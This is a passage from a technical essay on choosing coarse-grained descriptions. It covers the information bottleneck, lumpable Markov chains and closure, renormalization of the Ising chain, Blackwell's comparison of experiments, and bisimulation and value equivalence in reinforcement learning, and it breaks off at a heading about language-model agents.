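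But the clusters made little sense. A solution with three clusters put 1 in one, 7 in another and all the other digits in the third, and other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. The squared objective can't fix this, because the problem is the criterion for a good summary. One optimal summary gives the correct label with some probability and otherwise gives nothing, yet it sits at the same point on the curve as any more sensible summary of the same size. Someone compressing labelled photographs might hope that border collies would be merged with golden retrievers before they were merged with teapots, but the labels contain no information about which classes are alike.

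A little noise doesn't help much either. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that if Y is within a small distance ε of being a function of X, the solutions for different β all lie within about −ε log ε of the corner where Z is the label. The four-input example avoids this problem because its forecasts are far from certain and some pairs of forecasts are closer together than others.

### Which bits matter

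Those failures come from a particular kind of data. A more general objection is that someone must supply the relevance variable, and the bottleneck then gives every bit of information about it equal weight.

Suppose a hospital's records show whether each patient has a dangerous drug allergy, which one in a hundred has, and whether the patient's record number is odd. Let Y consist of both facts, and let the summary have only two classes. The allergy carries 0.08 bits, because it is rare, and whether the record number is odd carries 1 bit, so the bottleneck keeps the latter.

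Anyone choosing Y would leave out record numbers, but that means deciding beforehand what is relevant, which the method was supposed to help with. In real relevance variables, such as the next word in a text or the next image from a camera, important and trivial details are much harder to separate by hand.

Even with a single yes-or-no question, the same loss of information can matter to one user and not to another. Suppose a doctor uses the four inputs above to forecast Y and treats a patient only if the probability of Y = 1 is above 0.87. With all four inputs separate, the doctor treats a quarter of the patients. Merging the neighbours loses 0.014 bits of information and lowers the highest forecast to 0.85, so the doctor treats nobody. A doctor whose threshold is 0.5 makes the same decisions before and after the merger.

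One reply is that mutual information is the right measure for some users. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, say that intuition seems to have motivated its use at first, and that a firmer justification came later from *logarithmic loss*. Under this rule, a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened receives a penalty of log(1/q). Using the summary instead of the full data then raises the average penalty by exactly the amount of information lost. So the bottleneck is optimal for anyone whose errors are penalized this way, which is not true of either doctor.

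The other reply is to return to rate-distortion theory and choose a distortion that matches the stakes, such as one that penalizes a missed allergy thousands of times more heavily than a wrong record number. The equivalence that Harremoës and Tishby set out makes this easy, since it only requires replacing one distortion with another. But they also show that the bottleneck has properties that rate-distortion theory lacks when any other divergence is used as the distortion, so the change can lose those properties.

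Tishby and colleagues introduced the relevance variable because people rarely know the right distortion function. But when some errors matter more than others, I see no way to avoid choosing a distortion function.

Renormalization is a family of methods for removing detail from physical models step by step. In *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, Kline and Palmer (2021) relate it to the information bottleneck and remark that in most applications of renormalization, length or energy is enough to decide which details to remove first.

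## Third view: let the dynamics and the scale decide

The information bottleneck requires someone to specify what a summary should be about. Physicists usually let the system's dynamics determine more of this choice. They look for large-scale quantities whose future depends only on those same quantities, so they can calculate with these and ignore the smaller-scale details. A description with this property is *closed*. For example, the heat equation predicts later temperatures along a metal bar from the current ones, without tracking individual atoms.

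### When states merge cleanly

The simplest setting is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. In their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell gave the condition for merging states and getting another Markov chain. For any two states i and j in the same class, and for every class B,

P(next state in B | i) = P(next state in B | j)

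A chain that meets this condition is *lumpable*. Bisimulation makes the same demand for every action an agent could take.

Suppose a machine is new, worn or broken each morning, with these probabilities for the next morning:

| Today | New | Worn | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Broken | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who cares only whether the machine runs can merge "new" and "worn" into "running". Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in the natural world* that when two of three states merge, the only condition to check is that both have the same chance of moving to the third. Here both break with probability 0.1, so the merged two-state chain needs no record of the past.

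Now let a worn machine break with probability 0.4 and stay worn with probability 0.6. A machine just back from repair is new, so its chance of breaking by the next morning is still 0.1. If it survives, it may have become worn, so its chance of breaking rises to 0.2, then to 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30 on the following mornings. After n mornings of survival the chance is 0.4 − 0.6/(n + 2), which keeps rising. The merged process therefore has memory, and its best predictor has to count the days since the last repair.

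Oddly, discarding a distinction made the exact predictor larger. The detailed chain has three predictive states, while the merged one has infinitely many. Rosas and colleagues give a similar chain in which merging two states raises the number of predictive states from two to infinity.

The loss in accuracy is modest, though. Someone who knows only whether the machine is running today has an average of 0.846 bits of uncertainty about whether it will run tomorrow. Knowing the full record of running and broken days lowers this to 0.825 bits, and inspecting the machine lowers it to 0.783.

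### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues extend this idea to processes that need not be Markov chains. Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarse-graining of it. They define three ways Z can be self-contained.

Z is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

The second machine fails this test. For the next day alone, the gap is 0.825 − 0.783, or about 0.04 bits.

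Detailed histories can be grouped by the forecasts they give for Z, and so can histories of Z itself. Z is *causally closed* if the two groupings match one to one, so that every detail that matters to Z's future already shows up in Z's own history.

Rosas and colleagues proved that these two properties are equivalent. If the sortings match, they carry the same information. Conversely, if the record of Z predicts as well as the detailed history, then by the minimality argument for predictive states, the classes of the second sorting can only subdivide those of the first. But the second sorting already merges all histories of Z with equal forecasts, so no class is subdivided and the two sortings match.

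The word "causal" can mislead here, because both sortings use only the probabilities of a system left to itself. Rosas and colleagues say that causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if X includes everything that affects the system.

*Computational closure* is a relation between the ε-machines of X and Z, which are the smallest exact predictors of each. It holds if the predictive state of X always determines the predictive state of Z. Merging states in the ε-machine of X then gives the ε-machine of Z.

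If Z depends only on the present value of X, informational closure implies computational closure. Two detailed histories that give the same forecasts for X also give the same forecasts for any function of X. The predictive states of X therefore determine the classes of the first sorting, and closure makes those classes the predictive states of Z. The argument can fail when Z also depends on past values of X. Let X be a series of fair coin flips and let Z be the last two flips. Z is informationally closed, because its present value contains everything known about its next one. But X has one predictive state and Z has two, because the latest flip is also part of the next value of Z.

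The converse is false, as a four-state example adapted by Rosas and colleagues shows. States 1 and 2 form class A, and 3 and 4 form class B. From 1 or 3, the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. From 2 or 4, it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of As and Bs looks like fair coin flips. Its ε-machine has a single state, so computational closure holds trivially. Yet the detailed state determines the next class.

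The result also depends on how the chain starts. If it starts in state 2, the next class is always B, so the record no longer looks like fair flips. Kemeny and Snell distinguished *strong* lumpability, where merging states gives a Markov chain from any starting probabilities, from *weak* lumpability, where it does so only from some. Rosas and colleagues link informational closure to strong lumpability of the predictive states of X, and computational closure to weak lumpability. A disturbance can therefore break a description that is only computationally closed, but not one that is informationally closed.

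### A closed description that is also useful

Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest's gas model shows how much closure can reduce the number of states. A container has two connected chambers and n molecules. At each step, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber with probability q, and otherwise stays. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are in the chamber, so the chain is lumpable. For 40 molecules, 41 counts replace about 1.1 trillion detailed states, with no loss of accuracy in predicting the count.

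The count alone gives the right probabilities because the model has a symmetry, in that all the molecules behave alike. If some moved between chambers more readily than others, the total would not be enough, and the description would have to include a separate count for each kind.

Closure can't be the only requirement, however, because a closed description may not cover anything that someone wants to know. A description that puts every state in one class is always closed. So is a record of pure noise, since nothing helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues call such descriptions computationally trivial because their ε-machines have only one state.

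Lumpability is also uncommon. Rosas and colleagues remark that most coarse-grainings of a Markov chain destroy the Markov property. Modelers therefore usually have to decide what to do about a description that is not closed.

### Another variable or a memory

In the 1960s, Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori worked out exactly what happens to the equations of a system when one removes some of its variables. A system with two variables is enough to show the main result. Suppose we want to keep x and drop y, and their rates of change are

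x′ = −ax + by

y′ = cx − gy

Solving the second equation gives y in terms of its starting value and the history of x. Putting that into the first equation gives

x′(t) = −ax(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−g(t−s)) x(s) ds + b e^(−gt) y(0)

Two new terms have replaced y. The integral is a memory of past values of x, in which older values count for less. The last term is the effect of the unknown starting value of y. This equation is exact, so removing y has not simplified anything yet.

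The equation for x becomes simple if g is large, which means that y settles quickly compared with x. The memory then covers such a short time that x has hardly changed, and the integral is close to x(t)/g. The starting value of y also soon stops mattering. This leaves approximately x′ = −(a − bc/g)x, a closed equation for x alone. This is why physicists look for a *separation of scales*, a gap between the slow quantities they keep and the fast ones they drop. Without the gap, they must keep either y or a record of x's past values.

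*Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (Zhu, 2026) studies this choice in models of heat flow. In the simplest model, packets of energy move left or right at speed c or stand still, and collisions redistribute them over a typical time τ. The usual large-scale variables are the energy at each point and the heat flux, or net flow of energy.

Zhu prepares two states with the same energy and flux everywhere, but with different amounts of that energy moving. Where the first state has more moving energy, it has equally less stationary energy. Half the extra moving energy goes left and half goes right, so the net flow doesn't change. The moving energy soon leaves, and the energy profiles of the two states separate, at first in proportion to the square of the elapsed time. A deterministic model that starts from the energy and flux alone must give both states the same forecast,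 so it is wrong about at least one of them, however well it is fitted.

The model has to store how much energy is moving, either in a third variable or in a memory of past flux. Adding the variable fixes the problem completely. The memory works only if it reaches back far enough, and a model that starts with an empty memory still can't tell the two states apart. The influence of the unknown starting value falls as e^(−t/τ), so it takes about 5τ of observations to reduce it below 1 per cent.

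Zhu's larger test has 32 variables. Reduced models learned from simulations needed 16 variables to predict energy and flux to within 1 per cent, and 24 for 0.1 per cent. When Zhu also required the reduced variables themselves to evolve correctly, a condition closer to closure, the numbers rose to 24 and 32, so no reduction met the tighter tolerance. A model can therefore forecast well for a while even as its internal state drifts from the correct one.

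One of the learned variables was a mixture that the standard physical quantities did not capture. Removing it raised the error from 0.05 to 8.2 per cent, and refitting the rest of the model reduced the error only to 5.4 per cent. These are artificial systems close to equilibrium, with linear equations, so we can infer little about real materials from these numbers. But the results show that the number of variables a closed description needs can depend on the accuracy required.

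### Removing every other spin

Closure compares two levels of description, while *renormalization* repeats a coarse-graining many times and follows how the model changes. In 1966, Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping neighbouring parts of a magnet into blocks, and in the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a general theory.

The standard first example is the *Ising chain*, a row of tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbours tend to align, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

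exp(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …))

where K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. A large K means strong alignment.

To coarse-grain the chain, remove every second spin. This is *decimation*. The spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so adding up the contributions of its two values gives

exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃))

This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they don't. An interaction of strength K′ directly between s₁ and s₃ would give two values whose ratio is e^(2K′). The two descriptions therefore match, apart from a constant factor, if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, write the result as K′ = ½ log(cosh 2K). Since tanh K′ = (e^(2K′) − 1)/(e^(2K′) + 1), a standard identity turns this into

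tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

So half of the spins have gone, and the remaining ones form another Ising chain with a weaker interaction. Starting from K = 1 and repeating the step gives:

| Spacing of the remaining spins | K | Neighbours that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% |

After one more step K is about 0.01, and neighbouring spins in the renormalized model are almost independent. Spins eight places apart in the original chain already agreed only 56 per cent of the time. The renormalized model makes this weak correlation explicit and gives exactly the right probabilities for the spins it keeps.

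### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

A *fixed point* is a model that stays the same under coarse-graining. The Ising chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K (zero temperature), where all the spins align. Near a fixed point, a small change in a parameter typically grows or shrinks by a factor of bʸ when coarse-graining enlarges the length scale by a factor of b. The parameter is *relevant* if its effect grows with scale (y > 0) and *irrelevant* if its effect shrinks (y < 0).

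In the chain near zero temperature, tanh K is 1 − u for some small u, and squaring it gives about 1 − 2u. So u doubles each time the spacing doubles, which means that y = 1 and temperature is relevant. Even a very small temperature destroys the alignment over long distances. Near K = 0, by contrast, tanh K is small and squaring it makes it much smaller, so a weak interaction between neighbours soon makes no difference as the spacing grows.

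Two materials can differ in thousands of microscopic details, but if those details are all irrelevant, repeated coarse-graining takes both materials to the same fixed point. They then behave the same way at large scales, so a physicist modelling that behaviour can discard the details that distinguish them. This phenomenon is called *universality*, and it is most striking at a *critical point*, where a system is on the verge of changing its state. For instance, a two-dimensional Ising magnet has a critical temperature T_c below which most spins align. Close to T_c, the distance over which spins influence each other grows as 1/|T − T_c| on both square and triangular lattices.

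However, details such as the shape of the lattice are "irrelevant" only to questions about large-scale behaviour near a fixed point. Someone studying how the magnet behaves near the critical temperature T_c can ignore the lattice's shape, but would need it to calculate T_c, which is about 2.27 on the square lattice and 3.64 on the triangular one, in units of the interaction strength.

### Which variables should survive?

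The calculation for the chain was easy because decimation suits a chain. On a two-dimensional square lattice, each spin has four neighbours, and summing over that spin gives three different values, depending on whether the neighbours are all equal, split three to one, or split evenly. No single interaction between pairs can reproduce all three values. The new model must also include interactions between spins that did not interact before, and an interaction among all four neighbours at once. Further steps add more interactions. The traditional remedy is a *majority rule*, which replaces each two-by-two block with one spin that points the way most of the block does.

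Physicists chose such rules from experience. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) proposed a general criterion. Their method takes a block of the system, ignores a buffer zone around it, and treats everything further away as the environment. It then keeps the summary of the block that has the greatest mutual information with the environment. This is close to the information bottleneck with the environment as the relevance variable, except that the number of variables in the summary is fixed beforehand. The buffer matters because neighbouring parts of a system share much short-range detail that doesn't affect its large-scale behaviour.

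They trained a neural network to find such summaries from simulated samples, without giving it the energy function. Given two-by-two blocks of the two-dimensional Ising model and one variable to keep, the network weighted all four spins equally, which reproduces Kadanoff's blocks. Applying the method repeatedly to 128-by-128 lattices located the critical temperature to within 1 per cent. It also gave 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with an exact value of 1, for the exponent that describes how the range of influence grows near that temperature.

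Their harder test was the *dimer model*, in which short rods cover a grid so that each grid point is the end of exactly one rod. A mathematical transformation shows that the model's large-scale variables behave like electric fields, which look nothing like rods, and the network found those fields from the samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of strongly aligned spins that had no connection to the rods. These pairs were conspicuous, but the network gave them almost no weight because each pair was independent of everything far away. The most noticeable patterns in the data can therefore be a poor guide to what matters at a distance. A network trained to reproduce the samples as accurately as possible picked out different features.

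Lenggenhager and colleagues explain why this criterion should produce simple models. They proved that if the summary of each block keeps all the block's information about the distant environment, coarse-graining does not lengthen the range of interactions. In a chain with short-range interactions, the regions to the left and right of a block are independent once the block's state is known. A summary that keeps all the relevant information can replace the block, so the two regions are also independent given the summary, and the coarse-grained model needs no interaction directly linking them.

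A summary with a fixed number of values usually can't keep everything, and for that case they have calculations rather than a general proof. In the Ising chain, they reduced each pair of spins to one and compared different rules. Rules close to decimation, which keeps one spin and drops the other, retained the most information about the environment and produced almost no long-range or many-spin interactions. The majority rule retained the least, because when two spins differ, its result is random and loses the information that either spin alone would have given. In their small model of a two-dimensional system, the majority rule did better than keeping one spin. The same criterion therefore selects different rules for different systems, in line with what physicists had found by trial and error.

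Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) connected the two meanings of "relevant" in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*. They considered systems with short-range interactions that a field theory describes at large scales. When the buffer is very wide, the best bottleneck summary depends on the block only through the quantity that is most relevant in the renormalization sense. For the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, this quantity is the magnetisation, and their numerical solutions agreed closely with the prediction.

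Their formula also shows how quickly information decreases with distance. For this Ising model on a cylinder with a buffer twice as long as the circumference, the best summary stores nothing until the bottleneck's trade-off constant β reaches about 23. Each doubling of the buffer squares that threshold.

The evidence so far covers a few well-understood models. The wide-buffer result is derived for one class of field theories, and the other checks concern Ising and dimer models and some randomly diluted Ising chains. Gordon and colleagues leave other disordered systems, and systems out of equilibrium, for later work.

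### Systems without a gap between scales

The most common objection to this view is that it works only where fast and slow processes are widely separated. A molecule in the air of a room collides with another about every ten-billionth of a second, while the temperature of the room changes over minutes. Many systems have no such gap. In a turbulent river, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up again, down to sizes of a millimetre or less. In Andrei Kolmogorov's classic theory of 1941, the lifetime of an eddy is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as large lasts 63 per cent as long. Wherever a modeller draws the line, the largest eddies left out last almost as long as the smallest ones kept, so the memory term does not fade quickly and the description does not close. Small details can also have large-scale effects in living things, where a change to one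 molecule of DNA can alter the whole organism.

Renormalization itself doesn't need a gap, however. At a critical point, an Ising magnet has aligned patches of every size, and Wilson's theory was very successful in exactly this case. The theory relies on each step of coarse-graining resembling the last, so that one can work out the effect of many steps from the effect of one. Turbulence also looks similar over a range of sizes, but a river needs a constant supply of energy to stay turbulent, so it is not in equilibrium. The mutual-information results do not yet cover systems out of equilibrium.

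In biology, size may be the wrong way to decide what to remove first. Kline and Palmer suggest using a relevance variable, such as a biological function, to set the order. They worked this out for the case where all variables have normal distributions, and found that successive compressions combine as steps of renormalization do. The quantity b = β/(β − 1) multiplies from one compression to the next, just as enlarging a length scale by 2 and then by 3 enlarges it by 6. Two compressions with β = 2 therefore have the same effect as one with β = 4/3. This method doesn't need a natural length scale, but someone must again choose the relevance variable.

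Closure does not require a length scale either. Rosas and colleagues apply their theory to a *Hopfield network*, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off and the connections between neurons store a set of patterns. To predict how closely the network will match each stored pattern at the next step, it is enough to know how closely it matches each pattern now. For a network of thousands of neurons that stores five patterns, five numbers could therefore be enough. Each of these numbers depends on every neuron, so averaging over neighbouring neurons would not have found them. The example is encouraging for neuroscience, but it works because of the particular way the model stores patterns.

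In *Emergence*, a review of large-scale behaviour across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) recommends looking for an intermediate scale at which new units form and interact only weakly. In biology, cells are an obvious candidate for such units. Where they exist, a modeller can describe how the units affect one another without following everything inside them. There is no guarantee that every system has such a scale.

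If none of this works, the Mori-Zwanzig equation still holds, because it makes no assumption about scales. Without a gap between scales, though, the model needs more variables or a longer memory. In Zhu's models, the number of variables needed also depends on how far ahead one wants to predict and on when the observations begin. A modeller of turbulence can accept an imperfect description, as weather forecasters do, and decide how much error is tolerable over how many days. That tolerance depends on what the forecast is for, so the dynamics can't determine it.

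The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators take the objection further. They argue that evolution keeps producing new functions and new ways of life, and that nobody could list in advance the variables needed to describe them. Palessandro replies that in a finite system with known deterministic laws, a long enough search through the possible partitions would find those variables. But such a search quickly becomes impractical, since even ten states have 115,975 partitions. An organism has far too many possible coarse-grainings for anyone to search, so a biologist has to begin with some idea of which differences matter.

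## Fourth view: keep what changes the decision

In decision theory, the purpose of a model is to guide choices, so a distinction is worth keeping only if some choice depends on it. A model may therefore merge two situations when the same action is best in both.

In the bottleneck example, merging neighbouring inputs led the doctor with a threshold of 0.87 to treat nobody. If the patients with a probability of 0.9 are put in one class and everybody else in the other, the doctor makes the same decisions as with the unmerged inputs. This summary provides only 0.17 bits about Y, compared with 0.39 for the neighbouring pairs, but it is better for this doctor.

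### Better for every decision

Often nobody knows in advance which decisions a model will support. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision.

Suppose the world is in some state s, and a source produces the signal x with probability p(x|s). Another source, with signals y and probabilities q(y|s), is a *garbling* of it if

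q(y|s) = Σ g(y|x) p(x|s)

where the sum runs over the signals x. In other words, adding noise to x gives y, and the noise g does not depend on the state. *Blackwell's theorem* compares an agent who sees x with an agent who sees y, when each uses the best rule for acting on the signal. The agent who sees x can expect at least as high a payoff, whatever the actions, payoffs and prior probabilities of the states, exactly when y is a garbling of x.

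If y is a garbling of x, an agent who sees x can add the noise and follow the best rule for y, so x is at least as useful as y in any decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a geometric proof of the converse for finite sets. Let the available actions be the signals y themselves, so that an agent who sees y can copy it. The probabilities of each action in each state that an agent who sees x can achieve form a convex set, because the agent can randomise between rules. If y is not a garbling of x, then q, the probabilities produced by copying y, lies outside this set, and a flat surface separates the two. The coefficients of that surface define a payoff for each action in each state. With these payoffs, copying y earns more than any rule that uses x.

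In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with a proof for finitely many signals and removed that restriction.

The theorem can't rank every pair of sources. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be restated with two medical tests. Suppose half the patients are ill. A cautious test detects every ill patient but also flags 10 per cent of healthy ones, while a strict test flags no healthy patients but misses 10 per cent of ill ones. Each test provides 0.76 bits of information about the illness. If a correct diagnosis is worth 2 points for an ill patient and 1 for a healthy one, the cautious test scores 1.45 points on average and the strict test 1.40. Swapping the two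 values reverses the ranking, so neither test is a garbling of the other.

In another example by Rauh and colleagues, one source provides 0.66 bits about the state and another provides 0.31, but the best decisions earn 3/8 of a point with the first source and 1/2 with the second. Much of the first source's extra information identifies a state in which no action earns anything.

### Why a sufficient statistic serves every loss

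A summary T computed from data X is always a garbling of X. If T is sufficient for an unknown parameter t, then X is also a garbling of T. Someone who has only T can make up a data set by drawing from the distribution of X given T, which does not depend on t. For ten coin flips with four heads, this means picking one of the 210 possible arrangements at random. Whatever the coin's bias, the made-up sequence has the same probability distribution as a real one, so any decision rule for the full sequence does equally well on it.

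*Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* credits this result to Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. If T is not sufficient, the full data cannot be a garbling of it, so by Blackwell's theorem T is worse than the full data for some decision about t. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the coarsest summary that is as good as the full data for every such decision.

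A single known decision requires much less information. Suppose a gambler has seen ten flips, considers every bias equally likely beforehand, and must bet on the next flip at even odds. After k heads, the probability of another is (k + 1)/12, so the gambler needs to know only whether k is above 5, which reduces the 11 possible counts to two classes. If the odds make betting on heads worthwhile only when the probability of heads is above 0.8, two classes are still enough, but the dividing line moves to between 8 and 9 heads. A gambler who may face either bet needs three classes, and one who may face any odds needs all 11.

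A one-off decision never needs more classes than it has actions, since all data that lead to the same best action can share a class. This is no longer true when one decision leads to another.

### Decisions in sequence

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving from state s to s′ after action a, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is

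Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,b)

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions b.

A partition of the states is a *bisimulation* if, for any two states i and j in the same class, every action a and every class C,

R(i,a) = R(j,a)

P(C|i,a) = P(C|j,a)

This is the lumpability condition for each action, with equal rewards added. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that a partition that keeps every state separate also qualifies, so the useful partition is the coarsest one that does. An algorithm can find it by grouping states that have the same rewards, splitting any class whose members have different chances of moving to some class, and repeating the second step until no class splits. An optimal policy for the merged process is also optimal for the original.

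Suppose a robot stands at a door in a room whose walls have one of 10 colours. The door is open or closed, so there are 20 states. The robot can push, go or wait. Pushing opens a closed door. Going through an open door earns 1 point and takes the robot to a closed door in another room, where the wall colour is random. Nothing else earns points or changes the state.

The coarsest bisimulation has two classes, "open" and "closed". They differ because going earns a point only when the door is open. No further split is necessary, because going from any open door leads to a closed one, whatever the colours. With γ = 0.9, the best plan is worth 5.26 points from an open door and 4.74 from a closed one.

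Later, the robot's owner adds a reward of 1 point for each step spent waiting in a red room. Red rooms now differ from the others, so the robot needs four classes. It should pass through doors until it reaches a red room and then stay there, which is worth 10 points. A robot with the old model keeps passing through doors, and from a closed door in a red room it still earns only 4.74 points. A room is equally likely to be red in either of the old classes, so the class holds no information about colour, and by the data processing inequality no calculation can restore any.

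If there are no rewards, bisimulation merges all 20 states, because every action in every state earns zero and leads with certainty to the one class that contains them all. By this standard, a robot that explored the building before receiving a task would have no reason to remember even which doors were open.

### Nearly equivalent states

Bisimulation also requires exact equality. If we removed the reward for red rooms but gave the robot 1.01 points instead of 1 for going through a door in a blue room, it would again need four classes, even though the difference hardly matters.

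In 2004, Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the yes-or-no condition with a distance. A *bisimulation metric* satisfies

d(s,u) = max { |R(s,a) − R(u,a)| + γ W(P(·|s,a), P(·|u,a)) }

where the maximum runs over actions. W is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other, with d itself measuring the distance. Bisimilar states are at distance zero, and the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Here a blue room with an open door is 0.01 from any other room with an open door, while open and closed doors are about 1 apart. Merging the colours is therefore safe, and merging the doors is not.

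Small errors can build up over many steps, though. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proved the bound

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows the sum of these errors to grow a hundredfold.

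### A ladder of abstractions

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered the main ways of merging states from those that preserve the most to those that preserve the least. Preserving less allows coarser partitions. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises what is safe with each. The table also gives the number of classes in the door example when waiting in red rooms earns points. *Q-learning* estimates the values of actions from experience, without a model of the transitions.

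| What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning | Classes for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each class (bisimulation) | Optimal | Optimal | 4 |
| The value of each action under every policy that treats merged states alike | Optimal | Optimal | 4 |
| The optimal value of each action | Optimal | Optimal | 4 |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge | 3 |
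| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail | 3 |

Bisimulation preserves predictions of which class comes next, but it also keeps some distinctions that don't affect any sensible choice. The second level drops those predictions but can still be used to compare policies, including bad ones. The third keeps only the value of each action assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, so it can give the wrong value for an inferior policy.

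A model that preserves every optimal action value can still keep too much. In a grid world that Walsh and colleagues describe, the agent can change a colour, which carries a larger penalty for some colours than for others and does nothing to help it reach the goal. The model has to keep the colour because the penalty for this pointless action depends on it. If the model only had to preserve the best action and its value, it could keep just the agent's position.

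In the same way, the fourth rung merges the two kinds of red room, since the robot should wait there whether the door is open or closed. But other actions have different values in the merged states. Going is worth 7.0 points when the door is open, because the robot leaves, and 9.0 when it is closed, because the robot only wastes a step. A Q-learning estimate for "go" therefore depends on how often the robot visits each state, which changes as its behaviour changes. Learning converges if the behaviour stays fixed, and even without convergence the action with the highest estimate is the right one.

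The lowest rung, which merges states that share a best action, can fail even for a planner with perfect knowledge. Suppose an agent can go left to a room with 10 coins, or go right, picking up 1 coin on the way to a room with 1 more. The best action in both rooms is to take the coins, so this rung merges them. The merged model predicts the same future after either choice, so the agent goes right for the extra coin and ends with 2 coins instead of 10. To choose where to go, an agent needs to know how good each place is, as well as what to do there.

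### Models that may be wrong about everything else

A bisimulation gives correct probabilities for its classes. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed a looser standard in 2020, *value equivalence*, which lets a model be wrong about anything that doesn't affect its use in planning. As Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, restate it, one chooses a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. From every state, and for every chosen policy and function, the model must give the same average as the real environment for

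r + γ v(s′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Adding policies or functions rules out more models, and if the sets include all of them, only a perfect model remains.

Grimm and colleagues therefore weakened the condition to *proper value equivalence*, which requires only that the model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Even when the condition covers every policy, many models can satisfy it, and the best policy in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. A model of the door problem in which the walls change colour at every step also passes if colour doesn't affect reward and the policies being compared ignore it. They also show that, under mild assumptions, training DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero reduces an upper bound on how far its model departs from proper value equivalence.

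The guarantee covers all policies that choose a definite action in each state, and it can fail if even one is left out. If the missing policy is the best one, the model may undervalue it, and planning with the model may then select another. The standard also concerns only averages, so for a given value function, a model may predict certain arrival in a state worth 5 when the real outcome is equally likely to be a state worth 0 or one worth 10. Someone who must avoid the state worth 0 would need a model that keeps those two outcomes separate.

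### Compressing states and actions together

Rosas uses a bisimulation metric as the distortion in a rate-distortion problem, so merging states adds more distortion when it affects rewards more, unlike in the information bottleneck. The method also merges actions. For example, a model of walking can treat moving the right leg when the left is on the ground and moving the left leg when the right is on the ground as one action, "advance the free leg". An agent starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one when its learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

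Rosas tried this on three small tasks: finding a way through four rooms, driving a taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger, and fetching a key to open a door. The table shows how much of each problem remained, as a percentage of all state-action pairs.

| Task | State-action pairs | Bisimulation | Exact merging of states and actions | Approximate merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
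| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| Key and door | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Bisimulation merged nothing in any of these problems, but the approximate abstraction kept a third or less of the pairs and still led to an optimal policy. Most of the reduction came from states in the four rooms and from actions in the taxi task, where picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places. The last column converts stored bits into an effective number of pairs, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The problems are small enough for a computer to list every state.

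The distinctions a model needs to keep also depend on what counts as an action. A driver about to turn left has to know which lane the car is in. If "drive to the shop" were a single action, a rough location would be enough. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) proves that chaining such skills together never requires a finer partition and can allow a coarser one. In simulated navigation, the planner's state needed to hold less information as the skills became longer, because the skills handled details such as the position of the robot's body.

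### What a language-model agent has to remember

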